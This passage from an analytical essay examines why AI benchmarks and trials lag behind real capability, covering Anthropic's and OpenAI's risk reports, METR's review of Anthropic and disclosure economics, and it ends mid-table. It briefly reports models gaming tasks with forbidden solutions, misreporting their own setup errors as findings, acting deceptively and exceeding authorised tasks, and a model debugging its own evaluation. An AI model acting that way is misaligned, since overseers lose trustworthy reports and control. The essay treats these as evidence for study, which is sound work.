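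Testing for a given capability gets cheaper over time, but an evaluator who waits for the price to drop gets the result too late for it to serve as a warning, at about the time everybody else can afford the capability. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, while a thorough evaluation of the newest abilities cost millions of dollars annually.

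### Showing what a model cannot do

A saturated test is still good evidence that models can do the tasks in it. If the test is a fair sample of some kind of work, the result is useful to customers who need that work done. But the test no longer helps people who need an upper bound on what models can do.

A model's failures are weak evidence that it can't do a task, since a better scaffold or a bigger budget might turn them into successes. Even with a fixed setup, it takes many failures to rule out a low success rate. If a model fails all n independent attempts, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below roughly 3/n. Thirty straight failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 10%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300.

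Developers have got round this by testing for something easier than the ability they are worried about. For example, a model that can't speed up a short piece of machine-learning code can't replace a machine-learning researcher. But passing the test doesn't show that a model has the larger ability, because many systems that can speed up code could not do a researcher's job.

In February 2026 this method stopped working for one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy, the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests meant to rule out that ability. On a task that asked for faster low-level code, it produced a 427-fold speed-up, above the 300-fold cutoff that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. The model used an experimental scaffold to do this, and its speed-up with the standard scaffold was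 less than half as large.

Oddly, the model fell just short on a test for a lower threshold. It solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the cutoff was 22.5. This score is also a weak upper bound on the model's ability. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that many of the problems models often fail in this benchmark have automatic checks that reject working solutions.

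With its tests used up, Anthropic based the decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether improvements to tools and scaffolding could, within three months, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final count as none out of 16.

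METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rightly criticizes this survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same unanimous result as 16 who thought the idea absurd. Anthropic told staff on the form that the survey was one of the main inputs to the decision, and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It followed up only on answers that implied more risk, and one of the five people it followed up with never directly answered the question.

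METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. The public use is decent evidence, but it existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. Anyone who needed the upper bound to decide whether to release the model would not have had that evidence.

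### Leaks, tuning and setup

A test can also mislead long before it saturates if it is contaminated, meaning that a model has met the questions or answers in its training data. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so it built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5%. Some of the drop may be because the newer flaws are harder to exploit, so Astra's 61-point fall doesn't measure contamination alone. But Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the original and about seven times Sol's on the new version, so the old test had made Sol look too strong and the advance look too small.

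A developer can raise its leaderboard score without leaked test questions by training on material that resembles the test and adjusting the scaffold. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that his firm's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. Some of that was probably real improvement, but Slater called the public benchmarks "useless" and thought the field was still very far from measuring whether an agent could do something dangerous in a real environment. If a small company can top every leaderboard in a month, a high rank is little evidence of which system is more dangerous.

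The setup of a test can change a score as much as a new model can. ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on it that OpenAI looked for the cause and found that it was partly the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and when the record of the game grew too long, it cut off the oldest part. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and using a running summary instead of cutting off the oldest part, raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about one-sixth as much text.

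ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same effect in the successor, on games that are not public. Astra's best score with the standard harness was 62.7%, in a run that cost about $26,000. With a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, its best score was 99.9%, in a run that cost about $19,000. The higher-scoring run cost less, so a tight budget can't explain the gap.

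ARC Prize uses a standard harness so that every model faces the same conditions, which is a fair reason, and it now publishes both results. The common setup is arguably better for ranking models from different companies, but its 62.7% is the wrong number for decisions that depend on what a model might do with a skilled user. Even on the standard harness, the advance was very large. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

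### Better tests

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's work on benchmarks, is less pessimistic than most. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), he argues that only one kind of benchmark is exhausted, the kind built from text-only tasks that are easy to mark, take a few hours and are within the reach of human experts. Dropping any one of these conditions leaves plenty to measure. He found, for example, that the best models scored only about 40% when asked to match the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture to the steps in its manual. Burnham concedes that the new kinds of test take more time and money, but this is a bigger problem than he suggests because evaluators are short of time.

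Unsolved problems are the most attractive replacement because they have no known answers to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so marking is automatic. Each model gets $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the four other models solved none.

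This is much better evidence than a developer's announcement that its model has solved a famous problem. Such announcements leave out the failures and often the cost, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, and nobody has run the competing models on the same problem. But four of the five models score zero on the benchmark, so it can't rank those four. The 3% score also reflects a budget of $300 a problem, and a developer with a larger budget may do far better. Each problem can test only one generation of models, because once a solution is public, a later model may have been trained on it. Few other fields have a stock of open questions whose answers a computer can check.

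Tests with no maximum score avoid the problem of running out, so evaluators can use them for years and still see improvement. In AlgoTune, one of Burnham's examples, models try to make numerical programs run faster. But evaluators can't easily see what the improvement means. Anthropic's speed-up task also had no maximum score, and the company could not tell from a 427-fold speed-up whether the model could do a researcher's job. Open-ended scores also reward breaking the rules. Anthropic disclosed that in two parts of the same evaluation, Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions that the task had explicitly forbidden.

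Trials with people come closest to measuring what regulators care about, which is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. But they are slow and hard to repeat under the same conditions. Anthropic had PhD biologists write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus with the help of successive models, and counted the critical errors.

| Model | Time allowed | Mean critical errors |
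|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |

Comparing the models in the table suggests that Opus 4.6 was a step back. But the errors also fall with every extra day allowed, so there may be no difference between the models at all. Anthropic acknowledged that the conditions might account for some of the differences. All three results were still far above 1.8 errors, the level below which the company would have worried, so the trial provided an upper bound for these participants and this task, though it could not show a trend.

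The last remedy, having AI write the tests, is the only one aimed directly at the time it takes to build them. In Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski argue for using AI to speed up the work. The fully synthetic benchmarks in the study by Akhtar and colleagues had low saturation, which is encouraging, but they were also recent. AI can also help check tests. When Anthropic had Claude compare results across its evaluations, Claude found the forbidden solutions in the speed-up task, which staff had previously found only by reading transcripts of the runs.

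AI help does not shorten the 32 hours a person needs for a 32-hour task, so any test that reports results in human time still has that delay. More seriously, the model being tested may be the one providing that help. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively, and under time pressure, to debug the software evaluating it. The company saw no significant risk in this case because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous aims of its own. It also warned that, as schedules tighten, teams may accept changes to their tests that they don't fully understand.

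## Do test scores show what AI can do in real work?

Even a new and carefully built test can mislead a company that is deciding whether to buy AI. An insurer that wants a model to settle customers' claims will find plenty of scores for mathematics and coding but few for anything like its own work. It needs a test with high construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its users care about. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, illustrates the problem with the bar exam. Lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, so a model that passes may still be a poor lawyer. Passing is better evidence of a person's ability, because someone who can pass has usually learned many other things that lawyers need, and we can't assume this of a model.

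Scores on the same benchmark can be too low or too high. The automatic checks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench reject some solutions that work. But when human maintainers of the software projects reviewed solutions that had passed, they rejected about half, for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

Buyers get little help telling good tests from bad ones. Epoch AI reviews benchmarks, and in one batch last October it verified one benchmark, judged three flawed and lacked the information to assess four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

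A sound test's overall score may hide differences that matter to the buyer. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch's capability index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A software company that went by the overall score would have picked the weaker model for its purpose. The overall gap was also small, equal to the difference between Lee's figure for Fable 5.1 and the 166 given in Epoch's October newsletter.

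Test designers also have to choose which kinds of work to cover. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They chose the fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, and left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. The results may be a good guide to how useful AI is in chip design, but they are little help in judging how useful it is in real estate.

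### Marking a model like an employee

Epoch tested models more directly, on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and marked the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In the November round, Epoch again tested six models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the staff standard on any task.

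| Round | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Fable 5.1: 65% | GPT-6 Astra: 65% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2: 82% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |

The two November models are roughly level on Epoch's capability index, so a buyer could not have predicted the 17-point gap between them from the index. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points in about a month and OpenAI's did not improve. A company that had treated the two as equals in October would have had good reason to compare them again.

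Fable 5.2's 82% is the share of marking criteria that its work met, not the chance that it does a job properly. One unmet criterion can make a piece of work unusable. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the October results if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Such a report might earn most of the marks for method and presentation, but it would mislead anyone who acted on it.

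The study may also understate how useful models are. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. "None on any task" therefore covers only the tasks left after Epoch removed one that a model could do. Epoch also applied the standard of a specialist research group, and many buyers would accept less. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor, which is more relevant to a firm that would otherwise hire one.

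### Work that a program cannot mark

The models Epoch tested did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones, and METR found a similar pattern in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

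METR still saw progress in evaluation design, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar was set somewhat lower than usefulness. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

METR's tests of unreleased models show the same split. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 could solve some software tasks that every public model it had tested had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1, and METR (2026) still added its own tests, including one that has the model do open-ended research and write a report. METR (2026) found Mythos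 5.2 substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

How developers train models helps explain the split. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training process rewards successful attempts. This works best when a program can tell whether an attempt succeeded, as in mathematics and much of coding. Such tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so benchmarks include many of the tasks that training improves most. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to doubt that the acceleration in its benchmark data extends to work that is harder to verify.

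Buyers should therefore give test scores less weight for work that needs judgement, but nobody knows how much less. The right adjustment probably changes with each generation of models.

### When is a 50% success rate good enough?

The answer depends mostly on whether a person checks the output. Suppose a job takes someone four hours, and a model does it correctly half the time. The person spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures from scratch. The average job then takes 0.5 + (0.5 × 4) = 2.5 hours, a saving of more than a third. If checking takes three hours, the average rises to five hours, one hour longer than doing the job without the model.

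In general, if the model succeeds with probability p and checking takes a fraction c of the time the job would take by hand, then

share of time saved = p − c.

The formula leaves out the cost of running the model and assumes that the checker catches every failure. The second assumption may be getting less reliable. Mollick (2026), who used Fable 5.2 before its launch, reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its weaknesses were no longer simple errors or invented facts, which made them harder to describe. They are presumably harder to spot as well, so checking may take longer even as success rates rise. Using another model to check the work is risky, since the models in Epoch's November study preferred their own output to better human work.

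Without a checker, how accurate a model must be depends on the cost of its mistakes. Suppose the insurer saves $20 on every claim a model settles but spends $400 to correct each wrong decision. The insurer comes out ahead only if the model is wrong less than 5% of the time. At a 50% success rate, it would lose an average of $180 a claim.

Long jobs require far higher reliability at each step than short ones. If a model gets each step of a ten-step job right 95% of the time, and any error spoils the result, it gets the whole job right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To get the whole job right 95% of the time, it would need about 99.5% reliability at each step. Checking each step and retrying failed steps once would raise the job's success rate to about 97.5% if the second attempt were independent of the first. It usually isn't, because models tend to pass or fail the same task consistently.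 If errors cluster in a few difficult jobs, however, more than 60% of jobs will succeed without any checking.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), using figures from its own research staff, estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If checking an agent's work takes an eighth of the time needed to do the task by hand, the share of time saved rose from about 10% to about 33%, more than tripling while the success rate doubled.

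The average combines very different results for different types of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A company could hand over a great deal of work like monitoring. For work like writing serving code, the agents would be worth trying only if their output could be checked quickly, for example by an automatic test that rejects bad code.

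OpenAI's staff also chose which tasks to delegate, which could distort both the success rate and its trend. Researchers are unlikely to delegate work they expect an agent to fail at, so 46% is probably higher than the success rate on all their tasks of that length. But they may delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents, in which case the rise from 23% understates the improvement. Few customers will use agents as heavily as these researchers. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports daily bills of up to $23,000.

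Naam uses the same OpenAI data to argue that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than benchmark trends implied. If so, buyers can't correct for the gap by dividing benchmark figures by a fixed number, such as 33, his ratio for OpenAI. However, he estimates the benchmark figures by converting scores on Epoch's index into hours, and some of the gap may come from that conversion.

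### The trial that found a slowdown

Companies that distrust benchmarks often turn to trials of AI in real work, but these go out of date too. The best-known is METR's early-2025 trial, mentioned earlier. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

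With a 19% slowdown, a job that took two hours without AI would take about two hours and 23 minutes with it. The developers had forecast a 24% cut, to about an hour and a half. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

METR's study design deserved the attention it got. In an earlier experiment, AI sped people up by 56%, but the task was to build a very basic web server, which is unlike most software work. Other studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise both without getting the work done any sooner. METR's developers defined each job before the coin toss, so using AI couldn't change what counted as a job.

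Becker and colleagues also warned against generalising. The projects were large and had strict standards, the developers knew them extremely well, and only 44% had used Cursor before. They said later models might speed up developers in the same setting.

METR started a follow-up with newer tools later in 2025, and reported in February 2026 that the method had become less reliable. Some developers wouldn't take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Others didn't submit jobs that they didn't want to risk having to do without it. Both problems tend to exclude the work AI helps with most, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. It was also difficult to measure how long a job took when a developer had several agents working on different jobs at once.

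METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that tried to avoid this problem by letting everyone use AI and assigning them all the same task. Participants were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, and had eight hours of their own working time to make a program that fine-tunes a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

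The pilot shows how much one model improves on another, but a company deciding whether to use AI at all also needs a comparison with working without it. Speeding up a program is also a task that a computer can score. By the time METR published the result on 30 November, Anthropic had already moved on to Fable 5.2.

People still cite much older results. In November 2026, a reader commenting on the October post by Hong and colleagues cited a test on 240 real freelance projects, in which the best agent automated 2.5% of the work and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. The test is useful evidence about GPT-5, but that model came out in August 2025, so a company that rejected Fable 5.2 because of this test would be relying on results from a model more than a year old.

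### Does slow adoption give institutions more time?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all this matters less than it seems, because the pace of economic change depends more on adoption than on capability. In their account, a better model is only the first step. Companies then have to build products on it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. There is a limit to how fast each step can happen. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised production.

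Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, because a hospital or bank needs evidence from its own setting and often a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. If they are right, a government planning for changes in employment loses little when a measurement arrives six months late.

The Epoch study partly supports them. If a person still has to find and fix mistakes in every piece of work, a model with a much higher benchmark score may change little about how an office runs. But Hong and colleagues say the economic effect is slow because the models are not yet good enough. Capability had been the obstacle to automating chart-making at Epoch, and once a model could make acceptable charts, the group quickly began using it in daily work. A small research group can change its habits more easily than a hospital can, so this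 is weak evidence about the whole economy. Still, it suggests that adoption could speed up abruptly in jobs where models are now just short of the required standard.

The argument from slow adoption is much weaker for AI research. A developer can use a model before releasing it, and its staff are skilled users who need no outside approval. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has sped up about twofold since October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. The estimate is uncertain, and METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. But if it is even roughly right, adoption inside one company can change how fast frontier AI improves while most other companies are still running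 pilot projects.

Cyberattacks don't depend on general adoption either. A success rate too low to be useful to the insurer can also be enough for an attacker. If an attack works on 1% of targets and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 300 targets has about a 95% chance of getting into at least one. The failed attempts may cost very little. An attacker without access to a developer's best model also doesn't have to wait long for a comparable one. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier.

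Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, as they have with earlier automated methods. This is a good reason to give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a flaw can still be exploited until the organisations that run the software install the fix, and many of them are the same hospitals, banks and public bodies that adopt new technology slowly.

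## What do developers know that outsiders cannot see?

A developer's own staff can use stronger models than those available to hospitals, banks and attackers. They also know how the research is going and roughly what the next model will do. The best evidence of AI progress is therefore inside a few companies. Those companies have a stake in how other people interpret it, because their interpretation affects the companies' share value and which legal duties apply to them.

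Outsiders can't test a model that its developer has not released. They also can't see the developer's data on staffing, computing and research results, and releasing every model immediately would not change that. Outside reviewers see some evidence that they have to leave out of their published findings because it contains trade secrets.

### Unreleased models

According to people interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), both companies have internal models far more powerful than anything they have released. More than two dozen sources described debates inside the companies, where many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely and some want training to stop.

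The sources gave no scores, and people who fear a release have a reason to stress how strong the models are. But some results are public. As Mills notes, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. The gap is clearly large in mathematics, but nobody outside the companies can say how large it is in law or accounting.

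A developer may also hold back a model because it fails a safety test. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A customer or investor who had not read the news could not have told whether OpenAI had shelved a model or its research was slow, since no new product appears in either case.

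Staff at both companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders might then get products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics, without access to the underlying model. The public's measurement lag usually ends some weeks after a model's release, so without a release it would have no natural end.

Unreleased models can still affect outsiders. Mills attributes the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to such models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version just before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

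Leaving out internal models also distorts estimates of how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone can seem to show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise a steady pace. Including the newest internal models makes the jump look like part of a lasting acceleration and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

### Guessing at research from outside

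Developers publish some figures about their own research, and outsiders try to work out the rest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the amount of research each person was getting done, though he noted that others at METR disagreed.

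A simple formula shows how much such an estimate depends on its assumptions. Suppose that

research output = (code)^a × (everything else)^(1 − a),

where a is the weight of coding in research. If code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output doubles when a is one third (8^(1/3) = 2) and rises 2.8 times when a is one half. If the new code is twice as long-winded as the old, the useful increase is only fourfold, and the two answers fall to 1.6 and 2. An outsider doesn't know the weight or the quality of the code. Anthropic itself warned that eightfold was almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the company's figures, which it published days after filing to go public.

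Outsiders also have to guess how much computing power developers use. When Mythos Preview appeared, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered whether the jump came from an unusually large model. If so, it might be temporary, and progress would slow again once computing returned to its trend. The answer matters a great deal for forecasting the next model, but the forecaster could not find reliable figures for recent models and so left the question open.

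### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR saw such figures directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic to find out whether progress there had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the design, which included about fifteen interviews with staff and a review of internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The data also covered forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

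METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the main public evidence for it is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
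| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers pooled | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made nearly two years' worth of progress in the past year. At 1.1 times, it would have made about 13 months' worth, little change from before, and at 2.9 times, almost three years' worth. METR offered two explanations for the lower pooled figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

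METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, a possibility outsiders had been unable to rule out. That finding makes a return to the old pace less likely. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic exercised its right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table listing the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods have become) and details of the bottlenecks, so the public has the finding about bottlenecks but not the analysis behind it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it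 divides its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

Belief in the "about twice" figure depends on trust in METR, because the published calculations alone would support anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting at a stronger case than it was allowed to make, and he observes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their conclusion is more persuasive because they changed their minds after seeing the private data. But much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so even the full file might not settle the matter. METR also disclosed that a team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

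### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's risk reports explain why the company thinks its models are safe enough, and METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in two of them. According to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, the February report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR, which had other evidence, agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A careful outsider who had only the report could therefore have wrongly rejected its conclusion.

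METR also complained that the February argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. By August this had become the central issue, because Anthropic's safety policy included a threshold of two years of progress in one year.

The public version of the August report said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. Anthropic was even less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers from the private report to calculate that one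 of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

METR was right about the wording. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the typical error is 0.3 in either direction, the chance that the true value is 2 or more is about 46%. If that estimate is probably a little high and 1.87 is a better one, the chance is still about a third. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fits both cases, but it fits an estimate of 1.2 just as well, where the chance is close to zero. A yes-or-no answer loses the most information when the estimate is near the threshold, which is when people most need to know how close it is.

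Outsiders had some information about the speed-up. Mowshowitz recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September, put it at 1.5 times or more. Someone who combined the two statements could have placed the figure between 1.5 and 2, provided that both statements referred to the same measure and little had changed in the meantime.

That first condition matters because a company can compare its research pace with its own past or with what the pace would be today without AI. METR's figures are a doubling of the earlier pace, with 80% of the increase due to AI. Without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes research 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. Anthropic therefore reaches the factor of two on the first comparison but not on the second. This difference may explain some of the disagreement about the threshold. In its November review, METR said only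 that the July models had plausibly crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, writing that it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed it.

Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, and the company gave METR the private version that made the criticism possible, so none of this shows that Anthropic lied. But Anthropic chose how to phrase an uncertain result about its own threshold, and almost three months passed before the public learned how close the result was.

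### Should outsiders read silence as bad news?

Economists have a well-known argument that this kind of secrecy should not last. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. In their models, a seller knows the quality of a product, can prove it at no cost and can't get away with lying, and buyers know that the seller is in this position.

Suppose many developers each have an unreleased model worth between 0 and 100 to investors, with every value equally likely. If every developer stays silent, investors will pay the average, 50. Any developer whose model is worth more than 50 then gains by proving it. The remaining silent developers' models are worth 25 on average, so those with models worth more than 25 disclose too. This continues until only a developer with a worthless model has no reason to disclose. Investors should therefore assume that a silent developer's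 model is worthless, and no law is needed to make developers disclose.

The result changes if disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose that proving a model's worth reveals methods to competitors, at a cost of 10. A developer with a model worth t is indifferent between speaking and staying silent when

t − 10 = t/2,

because t/2 is the average value of all the models worth less than t. The solution is t = 20, so a fifth of the developers stay silent. If the cost is 40, t is 80 and four fifths do. The silent models are then worth 40 on average, against 50 for all models, and silence is only mildly bad news.

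Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, since training methods are valuable to competitors. But a company hiding something embarrassing would give the same reason, and readers cannot tell the difference.

Buyers in the 1981 argument also know that the seller has the information. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when some sellers don't have it, sellers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. If a quarter of the developers in the example don't know what their models are worth, those who do know will stay silent whenever the value is below about 33. This is realistic for AI, because a developer whose tests are saturated may not know how capable its new model is.

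A developer can show that a model finds software flaws by publishing the flaws, but it is harder to show the limits of what a model can do. Even a developer with a safe model may therefore have no convincing way to prove that it is safe.

The argument fails most seriously because investors and regulators disagree about what counts as good news. Anthropic was about to offer its shares to the public when METR's findings came out. An investor thinking of buying them might be pleased to hear that the company's research pace had tripled, but a regulator would be alarmed. If both assume the worst about the redacted pages, the investor concludes that progress is slower than METR says and the regulator concludes that it is faster, so at least one of them is wrong.

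A developer's silence is therefore weak evidence in either direction, unless outsiders know that the information exists and why they can't have it. METR's table of redacted material shows that the information exists, and is probably more useful than it looks. For example, it rules out the possibility that Anthropic had never estimated its algorithmic progress.

### Assessors on the inside

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders and lets them publish their conclusions. In disclosure theory, this is a way to make a claim credible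 without all the harm that making the proof public would cause.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The terms of these arrangements differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
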